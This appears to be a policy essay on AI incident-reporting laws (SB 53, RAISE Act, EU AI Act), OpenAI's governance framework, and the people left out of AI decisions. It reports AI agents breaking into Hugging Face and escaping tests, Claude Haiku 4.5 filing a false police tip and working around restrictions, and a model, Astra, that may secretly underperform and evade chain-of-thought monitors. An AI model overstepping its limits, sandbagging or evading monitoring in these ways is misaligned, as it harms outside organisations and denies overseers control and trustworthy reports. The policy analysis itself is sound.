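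The timing of the dismissals is weak evidence that OpenAI was punishing staff for speaking out. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) notes that all three had posted regularly about AI safety in the preceding weeks. If 60% of OpenAI's safety researchers were doing so, there would be about a 22% chance that three picked at random all were. If only 20% were, the chance would be under 1%. Public concern was not rare, since 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition for slower development, and the company evidently didn't dismiss most of them. That supports its claim that it didn't fire the three for speaking out, though a company that wanted to frighten its staff would need to dismiss only a few.

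Records would be much better evidence. If the leak was real, OpenAI should be able to identify the document, the recipient, the date and a written rule that already applied. It should also be able to show that the investigation began with the disclosure, not with a complaint about the person's views, and that it gave equal punishments for similar breaches by staff who had not criticised anyone. If a product manager sent a partner the same kind of material and got only a warning, the evidence of retaliation would be much stronger.

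Settling the three cases would require different records. Wang's should be the easiest, because it depends on whether the request to IT, the email log and the message to the executive exist. Korbak's depends on what OpenAI had authorised him to tell METR, and Balesni's on what senior managers knew and approved. The public has seen none of these records, so it can't tell which side is right. A court could order OpenAI to produce them if one of the three sued, although the company might withhold its lawyers' advice. The board's safety committee could ask for them now and appoint somebody who answers to neither the executives nor the researchers to read them and publish a finding.

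## What the law makes companies report, and what governments do with it

Filing laws require AI developers to publish certain documents and send others to a public body, even when nothing has gone wrong. A court can also order a company to hand over records, but only after somebody has sued it. California, New York and the European Union have filing laws. Illinois has passed one too, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the state laws by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank.

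### What companies must file

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act share much of their wording. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explains that Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the New York bill or replace its whole text with California's. The RAISE Act's sponsor, Alex Bores, negotiated to keep some of its stricter parts.

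In Europe, the AI Act sets the duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Independent experts prepared the accompanying Code of Practice, which is voluntary, to help developers show they comply, as Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* explains. Signatories whose models pose severe, large-scale ("systemic") risks must send the European Commission's AI Office a report on those risks before putting a model on the market, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

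| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Providers of general-purpose models; the strictest duties normally start at 10²⁵ calculations |
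| What they file or publish | A safety framework; a report with each new model; a summary, normally every three months, of catastrophic risk from internal use | The same, plus a statement of ownership and contacts every two years | A safety framework; a Safety and Security Model Report before a model goes on the market |
| Incident deadlines | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm |
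| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Receiving body | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The Commission's AI Office |
| Status | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025; enforcement since August 2026 for new models and from 2027 for older ones |

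The reporting deadlines in New York and California start at different moments. Suppose an engineer finds strong evidence of a reportable incident on 1 March and investigators confirm it on 11 March. New York's 72 hours start once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, so the report is probably due by 4 March. California's 15 days start when the developer "discovers" the incident. If that means the day of confirmation, the report isn't due until 26 March.

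The American penalties are small. A $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company that qualifies as large. A developer with $50 billion in revenue could face a European fine of up to $1.5 billion, 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation. New York's original bill set penalties of up to $10 million and $30 million, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

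The bodies that receive these reports also have very different powers. California's Office of Emergency Services must review developers' incident reports. But the statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), gives it no power to demand documents, inspect a model or halt a release, and only the attorney general can sue for penalties. New York's office can write regulations, and developers pay its costs. The European Commission can request information, gain access to models and recall them, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

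Both states exempt incident reports and summaries of internal risk from their public-records laws. The exemption is partly sensible, since a report might describe a weakness that others could exploit. The public will instead get an annual summary of anonymised figures. Neither law requires a developer to notify an organisation harmed by its model, though other laws, such as those on data breaches, sometimes do.

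SB 53 partly fixes the main weakness of voluntary safety policies, which is that no outsider can enforce them. A large developer must follow the framework it publishes, and the attorney general can sue if it doesn't. The developer can still rewrite the framework without anyone's consent, but it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days of a material change.

### How OpenAI turned the law into a document

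OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May to explain how it meets the Californian and European rules. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with SB 53, and OpenAI Ireland Limited for complying with the EU code. The Irish company's board oversees systemic risk for European purposes.

Proposals to change the framework can come from the Safety Advisory Group, the heads of safety systems and of preparedness, the chiefs of information security and compliance, the general counsel and executive leadership. The legal department oversees the process and decides which updates the framework needs. It also considers the factors that inform a yearly assessment of the framework's adequacy, including changes in the law and in what models can do. Material updates go to the board's Safety and Security Committee and to the Irish board "for oversight", but the framework doesn't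 require either body to approve them.

It makes sense for lawyers to lead on a document that has to satisfy two legal systems. But SB 53 penalises a company for breaking its own framework, which gives its lawyers a reason to promise little. It is much harder to show that a company broke a promise to do "appropriate" testing than a promise to finish a test in ten days.

OpenAI's text is consistent with that incentive, though it doesn't prove the lawyers had it in mind. Its definition of the highest cyber tier closely follows the Critical threshold in the older Preparedness Framework, but the text omits the promise to halt development at that threshold. The precise commitments are mostly administrative, such as the yearly assessment and the 30-day deadline for publishing a change, and both periods come from SB 53.

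The section on loss of control is vaguer still. The second of its three tiers covers a model that can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its chain of thought. Astra may come close to that description, since OpenAI admitted in September that it would probably not catch the model secretly underperforming. But in the framework OpenAI calls most of these tiers "exploratory" and attaches no particular safeguard to any of them. An attorney general who thought Astra belonged in the second tier would still have to find a promise that OpenAI had broken.

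### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, about two months after engineers first noticed some of the agents' unauthorised traffic. OpenAI disclosed the break-in, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes days later. California's law required none of these disclosures, according to a Politico report relayed in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). State officials confirmed that the break-in didn't meet the law's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

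SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Two require death or bodily injury, one from tampering with or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the other from loss of control of a model. A third requires actual harm from a catastrophic risk, for which the thresholds are more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or over $1 billion in damage. Nobody has reported harm of these kinds from the break-in.

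The remaining definition requires no injury. It applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. It excludes deception during a test designed to provoke such behaviour. The break-in arguably came close to meeting this definition, because the agents were being tested on hacking skill, not deception. But "materially" is open to interpretation, and the developer interprets it first. Under OpenAI's framework, the company's own staff investigate an incident and then assess whether they have to report it.

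On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. According to Constantin, OpenAI wants the law to cover models still in training or evaluation and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. OpenAI would define these incidents as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed an earlier and broader bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it in 2024.

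### The false tip in Philadelphia

Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip in July 2026 to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, so it probably took up little of detectives' time. Anthropic took about two months to detect and report the tip, a delay that the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune and The Business Times.

On 9 October, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

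The false tip was far below SB 53's thresholds. Even if it had counted as a critical safety incident, Anthropic would not have missed a reporting deadline by taking two months to notice it, because the 15-day period starts only when the company discovers the incident. Such a deadline puts no pressure on companies to look for incidents quickly, or at all.

OpenAI's proposed duty to monitor would help with that, but its proposed definition would probably exclude this case, since anyone can send the police a tip without getting past police security. A rule based on near misses would cover both incidents. Aviation authorities collect reports of near misses because an error that did no harm once can be fatal if it happens again.

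The EU focuses more on detection. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that the Commission considers the early signs of an incident "dispersed, ephemeral, and easily lost", and so expects providers to track and document them continuously. The Commission also states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. That should make companies more willing to report, if courts and journalists take the same view.

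### The lawsuit and the federal inquiry

The authorities that pursued the two companies used laws that don't depend on a filing. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. According to its title, the complaint seeks abatement, an injunction and civil penalties. Abatement is an order to remove a hazard, typically a public nuisance, so the state seems to be relying at least partly on law much older than AI. If the state wins, a court could order OpenAI to change its safeguards, whereas breaching the filing duties in SB 53 carries only civil penalties.

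The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, began an inquiry in the summer. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios reported that the FTC had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and had said that people at other AI companies received similar demands. Anthropic warned that the inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

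Neither case has yet produced a penalty. But an agency can use a subpoena to make a company answer questions about matters the company could leave out of a quarterly summary. The Commission's power covers only unfair or deceptive practices, so it is much better suited to a company that told customers about safeguards it didn't have than to one whose agents harmed an organisation that wasn't its customer.

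### "Trust but verify"

SB 53 is based on an idea called "trust but verify", from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, describes the "evidence dilemma" that the idea is meant to ease. Policymakers who act too early may entrench a bad rule, but waiting leaves society exposed. The state therefore trusts companies, which have much of the technical knowledge, to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it. Public bodies then verify what the companies claim.

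SB 53 relies much more on trust than on verification. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's suspicions. Newsom said that the law "does a little, not enough". According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, an earlier draft required yearly third-party audits, starting in 2030 to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow. The final law only requires large developers to describe their approach to using third parties.

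Singer and colleagues defend SB 53 as a first step, but concede that California needs stronger ways to evaluate models and more information about serious incidents. Officials still have to work out how detailed a framework must be and how to sort the incident reports they receive. They need people who understand the models, and such people are scarce. Since working on the Carnegie study, one of its writers has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has moved to OpenAI. The office is recruiting from the same small group of experts as the companies it has to check.

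### What a court can check

A court enforcing SB 53 could establish whether a developer published its framework, sent its summaries and took a step that the framework required. Even with more experts, it would struggle to judge whether the step was any good, because the law sets no standard for that. A developer whose framework calls for one weak test therefore complies by running that test.

Caputo (2026) recounts in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* how American courts reached a similar position with government agencies. As regulation grew more technical, judges found it harder to tell whether an agency's answer was right. They came to rely on records, reasons and disclosure, and increasingly treated procedure as a proxy for substance. In one case that depended on emissions modelling, Justice John Paul Stevens admitted, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." Procedures still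 accumulated, and changing one number in the air-quality standard for fine particles took three years, 700,000 comments and a 200-page explanation. Caputo hopes AI tools will let courts test an agency's assumptions instead of "merely confirming that a paper trail exists".

SB 53 doesn't require anyone to check whether a company's safety framework is plausible, whereas a court reviewing an agency's decision would check at least that.

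The ban on materially false or misleading statements comes closest to a test of substance, but it exempts statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith. Nobody drafting Anthropic's February Risk Report knew that contractors' exchanges were bypassing the biology filters. If the state challenged a statement in that report about the filters, Anthropic could fairly easily show good faith, so the case would depend on whether it was reasonable not to have checked.

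Courts can judge whether safeguards are adequate when the law requires it. A court may have to do so in the case against OpenAI, with experts testifying for each side. But the court would be ruling after the break-in, whereas filing laws are supposed to help prevent one.

### When companies' own structures define the law

If courts mostly check paperwork, the paperwork may gradually become the legal standard. Lauren Edelman called this process "legal endogeneity", meaning that the content of a law comes partly from the organisations it regulates. She set out the theory most fully in *Working Law* (2016).

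Edelman's evidence came from American employment law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but left it unclear what employers had to do. Employers created equal opportunity offices, written policies and complaint procedures. Personnel managers and lawyers promoted these as the proper response, and often recast complaints about rights as management problems, such as a clash of personalities. Employees and eventually judges came to see these structures as compliance.

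Edelman and colleagues examined more than a thousand federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges became more likely over time to treat the existence of such structures as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked. In 1998 the Supreme Court held that an employer can defend itself against some harassment claims by showing that it took reasonable care and that the employee unreasonably failed to use its complaint procedure.

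With AI, legislators wrote companies' own structures into law before any judge was involved. In SB 53, California's legislature noted that the major developers had already established frameworks as "an industry best practice", and made them compulsory. Under the law, developers can use a system card as the report that must accompany a new model. They are also asked to explain how they use "industry-consensus best practices".

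The legislature had few other models, so copying the industry was not necessarily a mistake. It also added duties that not all companies had accepted, such as penalties for ignoring a framework and regular summaries of the risks from internal use. No ruling has yet tested the theory's most important prediction, that judges will infer safety from the existence of a framework. The suit against OpenAI could test it if the company offers its frameworks as proof of reasonable care. The court could then accept them as proof or ask what the staff did with them.

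### How staff treat legal requirements

Edelman's process starts inside the organisation, where staff turn a legal duty into a routine. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026), in *Engaged AI Governance*, studied that stage at an AI start-up with about ten people in development and related roles. Jarvers, who was also the company's AI governance officer, drew 14 requirements from the EU AI Act, covering areas such as documentation, data and human oversight. In a workshop, three groups of staff compared the requirements with their current practice, proposed ways to meet them, and ranked the proposals. The researchers surveyed staff before and after, and tracked what happened to three of the requirements.

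The developers already met some requirements, wanted to do what others required anyway, and saw a third group as administrative overhead. They prioritised requirements that helped users or their own work, and regarded those that were mainly for verification as box-ticking.

This is a problem for filing laws, because most of what a company files is meant to let outsiders verify something. But it also suggests that symbolic compliance can be limited to parts of a law. Engineers need a complete log of what a model did to repair faults, and an inspector can use the same log. They have much less reason to take care over a quarterly summary for an office that never replies. California's office could give them more reason, with little effort, by sending back questions.

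The study is a small and rather favourable test. It covers one company, whose governance officer helped evaluate his own workshop. The company's products fell outside the Act's high-risk categories, so it didn't have to satisfy an inspector, and the researchers set aside duties that mainly concerned external verification, such as formal conformity assessments. The results fit Edelman's account of how managers and staff reshape legal duties, but they can't show whether judges later defer to the reshaped versions.

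### The governance inversion hypothesis

Meyer and Rowan argue that an organisation's formal structures may have little to do with its real work. Frimpong (2026), in *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis*, proposes that these structures can weaken control. As regulation expands and AI systems grow more complex, an organisation may become more visibly governed while losing power over what its systems do. Frimpong derives this hypothesis from earlier theory and hasn't tested it.

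Frimpong suggests four mechanisms. Authority is split among the legal, compliance, risk and technical departments. Organisations add committees that look responsible but can't stop anything. Control passes to outside suppliers, although the organisation remains answerable for the results. Finally, people who have the authority to intervene don't use it.

The hypothesis is mainly about banks, hospitals and other organisations that buy AI, so dependence on suppliers matters less for companies that train their own models. Fragmentation could matter more. OpenAI's framework gives roles to two companies, an Irish board, a board committee, an advisory group and a legal department, and each could assume another had dealt with a problem.

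In 2026, OpenAI paused some work on Astra within a day of its first finding, so its many committees didn't stop it from acting quickly in that case. But it was following its own policy, not a legal duty to file reports, and one quick decision doesn't rule out slower ones elsewhere.

A better test would compare how long a company takes to stop a misbehaving agent before a new legal duty takes effect with how long it takes afterwards. If companies took longer as they added compliance posts, and the incidents had not become harder to handle, that would give some support to Frimpong's hypothesis. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so companies could start recording these times now.

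### Whether disclosure leads to stronger rules

Supporters can accept much of this criticism and still defend filing laws. AEI calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Singer and colleagues see SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later policy, including federal policy, which now relies heavily on voluntary promises such as the White House Accord. Collecting reports first is reasonable because a legislature that knows little about AI incidents will probably write a bad rule about them.

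The break-in at Hugging Face partly supports this defence. OpenAI's disclosure gave legislators a concrete example of what SB 53 missed, and within weeks the company was asking for an amendment. But OpenAI disclosed the break-in through a voluntary announcement, not a filing. California's first annual summary of critical safety incidents, due from 1 January 2027, could therefore list none, even though three companies' models escaped from their tests during the year it covers.

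SB 53 also requires the state's Department of Technology to advise each year on whether to update the law's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department does not have to review the definition of "critical safety incident", which excluded the break-in.

New York is better placed to learn from its filings. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lets the new office recommend changes to any part of the law in its annual report, starting in 2028. The office can also consider adding reporting requirements by regulation, which might let it ask for reports of near misses without waiting for the legislature.

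## Who is left out of the decisions

Public offices get information about AI models through filing laws, and executives and directors get it through approval chains. Most of the people affected by a model get no such information and have no say. They can be left out without anyone deciding to exclude them. A policy may define risk in a way that omits their losses, or call for advice from experts who know nothing about their situation. Confidentiality may keep them from learning that a decision concerns them, and if they do find out, they usually have no right to be heard or to appeal.

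### Harms below the threshold

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which addresses the company's legal duties, lists as a systemic risk the possibility that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in damage or losses, in a single incident.

If a tax service built on a model misapplies a new rule and costs 10,000 customers $5,000 each, the total loss is $50 million, a twentieth of the financial threshold. The same mistake would exceed the threshold only if it affected more than 200,000 customers, although each would still lose $5,000.

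The words "single incident" narrow the definition further. If a hundred services built on the same model each made a separate $50 million mistake, the total would be $5 billion, but OpenAI could treat them as a hundred incidents, each far below the threshold. Other harms, such as an applicant being wrongly denied a job, are hard to add up because they have no standard price.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets an even higher threshold. It counts harm as severe only if thousands of people are killed or gravely injured, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. Even if $200 billion is enough, the tax mistake would have to affect 40 million people. Before OpenAI tracks a risk in the strictest way, the risk must also be "net new", meaning that nobody could have caused the same harm without advanced AI, but ordinary tax software could already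 make expensive mistakes. Anthropic gives no figure in its safety policy, but uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or "fundamental destabilization of global systems".

Other policies would cover the tax mistake. OpenAI's usage policies forbid customers to automate high-stakes decisions without human review in areas such as employment, housing and finance. Anthropic leaves harms outside its safety policy to its own Usage Policy and its research on AI's effects on society. Fortune reported that when OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation as a tracked risk in April 2025, it planned to rely on its terms of service and on monitoring use of its models. Under rules like these, a developer can warn the tax service or cut it off. The tax service's customers would still have to recover their money from the service under contract or consumer law,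 and they may have no contract with the developer.

OpenAI and Anthropic give reasons for keeping their severe-risk procedures narrow. OpenAI says a high bar gives the worst risks attention in proportion to their size, and Anthropic wants its policy to focus on its most central measures rather than every obligation the company has. A safety committee that reviewed every billing error would have less time for models that could help someone build a biological weapon.

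The severe-risk procedure doesn't cover harms that fall outside the definition of severe risk. No committee has to receive a report on tax mistakes, for example, and no executive has to explain in public why the company accepted that risk. A developer could keep the severe-risk procedure as narrow as it is and add a lighter one for common harms, with a named person in charge and a published count of complaints.

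### Experts, secrets and the right to object

The definition of risk also influences whom a company asks for advice. OpenAI writes in its governance framework that it "may" seek input from outside experts and other stakeholders. The sources it names are academic researchers, independent specialists, industry bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum, and governments. Anthropic's external reviewers need significant experience with tests for dangerous AI capabilities. These are the right people to ask whether a model could help make a weapon, but they are less likely to know how a benefits office treats someone whose application a computer has rejected.

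OpenAI could invite a trade union or a tenants' group as a stakeholder, but the framework does not require it to. People affected by a system sometimes know facts that the company and its experts have missed. They can report what the system did to them without knowing how it works, just as a patient can describe a side effect without understanding the drug.

Confidentiality can exclude people without their knowing it. A person whose photograph is in a training set may never find out, whereas someone reading a redacted report at least knows there is something to ask about. Those who do know, such as the contractors who sort the photographs, often sign non-disclosure agreements. These agreements can protect the person in the photograph, since a contractor who described it in public would make the intrusion worse, but they can also stop the contractor from warning that person. An exception for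 reports to a data protection authority would avoid most of this conflict.

Outsiders who discover a problem can send OpenAI a support ticket or an external report form. The company lists both among the ways it may learn of a safety incident. The framework contains no promise to answer these outsiders, hear their side or let them appeal. OpenAI's own staff can at least expect an acknowledgement when they report misconduct.

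The courts are the main alternative, but American federal courts hear only people who have suffered a concrete injury, a requirement called standing. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list that includes terrorists and drug traffickers, and had sent the reports of 1,853 of them to other businesses. The US Supreme Court held that only those 1,853 could claim damages for the false alerts, because an error nobody else had seen hadn't yet harmed the other 6,332. An AI system could likewise misjudge thousands of people who would have no claim in a federal court until somebody acted on the result. Even then, they might not find out.

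### The people who label the data

In February 2026, workers at Sama, an outsourcing company in Nairobi, told two Swedish newspapers that they watched and labelled video from Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses so that Meta's AI could learn to interpret what the glasses recorded. The videos showed people undressing, having sex, using the toilet and handling bank details. According to The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people who saw*, the workers had no way to flag videos that seemed to have been recorded without consent, and risked their jobs if they refused the work.

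Meta ended the contract less than two months after the story appeared, and on 16 April Sama gave redundancy notices to 1,108 people. Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) reports that Sama tried and failed to keep the work. The workers got six days' notice. Kenyan law generally requires a month's notice of redundancy or pay in its place, so six days may be how soon the work stopped rather than all that the staff were owed.

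Meta said Sama didn't meet its standards, but wouldn't specify which ones. Sama replied that nobody had told it of any failure. Naftali Wambalo, who co-founded the Africa Tech Workers Movement, accused Meta of retaliating against people who had spoken out. The timing is consistent with retaliation, but also with Meta dropping a supplier that had caused it bad publicity. The workers had little way to establish which was true, because they had no contract with Meta, which made the decision.

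Outsourced workers' recourse was mostly the courts. In 2024 Kenya's Court of Appeal allowed former Sama workers to sue Meta in Kenya, even though Sama had employed them. They had moderated violent and sexual posts for Facebook until 2023, some for as little as $1.50 an hour. Clinicians assessed 144 of them and found severe or extremely severe symptoms of post-traumatic stress in 81%. All 144 were taking part in a lawsuit, so the figure can't show how common such symptoms were among all moderators.

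Nabiswa reports in *Outsourcing boom faces scrutiny over cost of digital labour* that more than 100 former workers are seeking accountability for their conditions. In November 2026, Sama told its creditors that it was liquidating and cited the lawsuits, according to *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026). Creditors of a liquidated company share whatever is left, so a worker who wins a case against Sama may collect little. It therefore matters more than before whether Meta itself must pay. Ngugi (2026) reports in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* that the moderators are still pressing Meta.

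### People whose images and books train models

The people in the glasses videos had even less say in the decisions than the workers who labelled the videos. The wearers had opted into sharing data for AI training, though one worker told reporters that they probably didn't know what they were recording (Fortune, 2026). Anyone else in the room had not agreed to any of this. A small light on the frame shows that the camera is on, but not that a stranger in another country may watch the recording.

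In response, Britain's data protection authority asked Meta how it handles the footage, and Kenya's announced an investigation. In the United States, a law firm sued on behalf of consumers, who complain that Meta advertised the glasses as "designed for privacy, controlled by you". Because this claim is about advertising, it fits people who bought the glasses much better than bystanders who appear in the videos. In September, *‘Feeding the beast’* (Hong, 2026) reported another lawsuit, which alleges that Meta used the glasses to train its AI.

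Authors have had more success in challenging a decision made without them. In 2021 and 2022 Anthropic staff downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate libraries without notifying the authors, some of whom later sued. In June 2025 federal judge William Alsup ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training a model on books was fair use, but that keeping the pirated copies as a permanent library was not. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 482,000 books, and Alsup gave the settlement preliminary approval in September 2025.

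Those books amount to about 7% of the downloaded copies, partly because many copies were duplicates and partly because the settlement covered only books registered with the US Copyright Office by certain deadlines. Authors whose books were never registered, including many outside the United States, got nothing. Neither did authors whose books Anthropic had bought second-hand and scanned, because the judge had ruled this practice lawful. The settlement compensated people for the way Anthropic obtained their books but gave them no say over whether it could train on them.

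### People judged by AI systems

Derek Mobley, a job seeker over 40, applied for more than 100 jobs through software made by Workday and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Mobley sued in 2023, alleging that Workday's screening tools discriminate by age, race and disability. In May 2025 a federal judge let the age claim proceed on behalf of other applicants over 40. Workday denies discriminating and says employers make the hiring decisions.

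That defence shows why such cases are hard to bring. The employer chose to use the software and set the criteria, while Workday designed the tools that apply them. Applicants typically got an automatic email without reasons, and couldn't tell whether a person had read their application. Mobley had to apply many times, to many employers that used Workday, before there was a pattern to complain about, and most applicants never see one. Workday says employers rejected about 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period the case covers.

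Workday isn't a frontier AI developer, but if a screening tool were built on such a developer's model, applicants would find it harder to hold anyone accountable, because a third company would share responsibility and could blame the other two. People judged by their own employer at least know whom to sue. Channels Television's *Meta Employees Allege Discriminatory AI-Driven Layoffs* (2026) reports that in July 2026, 26 Meta employees accused the company in court of discriminatory layoffs driven by AI. Meta's spokesperson said the claims had no merit.

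### The neighbours of a data centre

In 2024 xAI built a data centre called Colossus in south-west Memphis, near Boxtown, a mostly Black neighbourhood with a long history of industrial pollution. The company, the local chamber of commerce and the city's utility had arranged the project largely in private. Some of the people involved had signed non-disclosure agreements, and several city council members said they learned of the project when the public did.

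To get electricity quickly, xAI brought in gas turbines and ran them without an air pollution permit. The county health department held that temporary turbines didn't need one for their first year. By the spring of 2025 there were 35 on the site. The mayor said that only 15 were running, but environmental lawyers working with residents flew over with a thermal camera and found 33 giving off heat. In this case, people outside the official process supplied better evidence than the officials had.

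In April 2025 the health department held a hearing on a permit for 15 turbines and heard from hundreds of residents, many of them strongly opposed. xAI had already been running some of the turbines for months, so the hearing was about whether those could stay. The department granted the permit in July, with limits on pollution. Local groups appealed, and the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, announced that it would sue under the federal Clean Air Act.

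xAI's project also brought investment and tax revenue to Memphis. The revenue goes to the whole city, but the turbine exhaust mostly affects the people downwind. A hearing before the turbines arrived would have let those people ask for pollution controls while adding them was still cheap.

### Countries without a regulator

At the end of 2025, xAI made it easy for users of the social network X to edit other people's photographs with Grok, xAI's chatbot. People quickly used it to undress women, and sometimes children, in pictures they had found online. xAI had given the people in the pictures no notice and no way to refuse.

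The response depended largely on where the victims lived. Britain and the European Union opened investigations. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok in January 2026 and restored access after the company promised better safeguards. X then stopped Grok's account on the network from editing images of real people to put them in revealing clothes. That restriction applied everywhere, but X promised to block new images of real people in underwear or swimwear only in places "where it's illegal".

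A woman in a country with no such law could therefore get less protection from the same product than a woman in Britain. Her government might have no authority that could demand records from xAI, and the company might have no office or assets there for a court to reach. She could report the picture to X, but X would be judging a complaint about its own chatbot. Indonesia and Malaysia show that a government can get concessions by blocking a service even if it can't inspect the company. A small country has less power to do this because a developer loses little by leaving. A ban also takes the service away from people who use it for other things.

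### What Canada's AI Register shows and omits

Public records of AI systems could help people like these find out who is judging them. Canada published its first federal AI Register in November 2025. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed the entries for all 409 systems in it. They counted the systems by who uses them, who built them and whether they draw on personal information. They also studied how departments wrote about data, errors, staff training, law and human judgement. They did not examine how the systems work in practice.

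The register is valuable as an inventory. It covers 42 of the more than 200 federal organisations. About 44% of the systems were still in development and 39% were in use. Outside suppliers had built 38%, and Microsoft was the largest supplier, with 46 systems. About 21% use personal information, and departments didn't specify the data for another 24%. Journalists and members of parliament can now ask about systems they might otherwise never have heard of.

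Government employees are the intended users of 86% of the systems, but a tool for staff can still affect the public. The border agency's SSAName3, for example, helps officers flag high-risk travellers and goods. It draws on 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system in the register. Das and colleagues found almost nothing in its entry about how officers review a match. A traveller pulled aside by an officer can't learn from the entry whether a flag makes a search compulsory, how often flags are wrong or how to correct one.

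According to Das and colleagues, the register has fields for a system's users, developer, capabilities and results, but none for the people it is used to judge. Entries rarely describe staff training, and many don't mention errors. Some departments called a system a "pilot" or an "experiment", which at least warns readers that it may not work. Others promised speed and accuracy without mentioning limits. Das and colleagues conclude that the register offers "visibility without contestability", because the public can see that a system exists but can't use the record to challenge it.

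Canada's immigration department uses software called Chinook to process applications for visas, study permits and work permits. This well-known tool has no entry under that name, though Das and colleagues allow that it might appear under another. The department has said that Chinook doesn't use AI, which could explain its absence. For a rejected student, the effect is similar to that of OpenAI's $1 billion threshold, because the definition of AI keeps the decision off the record whether or not it was fair.

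As a second safeguard, Canada requires departments to assess the impact of automated decision systems and publish the results. But Das and colleagues cite a separate count that found public assessments for only 4% of 303 automated tools. The duty doesn't cover every use of AI, so some of those tools may not have needed an assessment, but the gap is large.

The study has limits. A short entry can't describe a whole office, and a department may train its staff well without mentioning it. The coding also depended on the researchers' interpretation, and they did not calculate how often they agreed. Their criticism of what the record omits still holds, because anyone can check the entries. Canada could fix much of the omission cheaply by adding fields for the people affected, known errors and where to appeal.

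### A vote, a hearing, notice or compensation

Developers have good arguments against wider participation. Few people can judge whether an attack on a hardened browser shows that a model is dangerous, and explaining the attack in public could help criminals copy it. Some decisions are urgent, and a month of public hearings would only have delayed OpenAI's first restrictions on Astra. A widely used model also affects billions of people, too many for any procedure to include.

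This is a strong objection to giving everyone a vote on each release. But people can have other rights in a decision, and most of these require much less of them.

| Right | What an affected person gets | When it is possible |
|---|---|---|
| Vote | A share in making the decision | Before the decision |
| Hearing | A chance to give evidence and objections to whoever decides | Usually before; soon afterwards in an emergency |
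| Notice | Knowledge of the decision and of where to complain | Before or after |
| Compensation | Money or repair for a loss | After the harm |

American law has long treated decisions about a few people differently from decisions about everyone. In *Londoner v. Denver* (1908), the US Supreme Court held that the city had to hear property owners before charging each of them for paving a street. Seven years later, in *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization*, it held that officials could raise the valuation of all property in Denver by 40% without hearing each owner. The Court reasoned that when a rule covers a great many people, they have to protect themselves through their power over those who make it.

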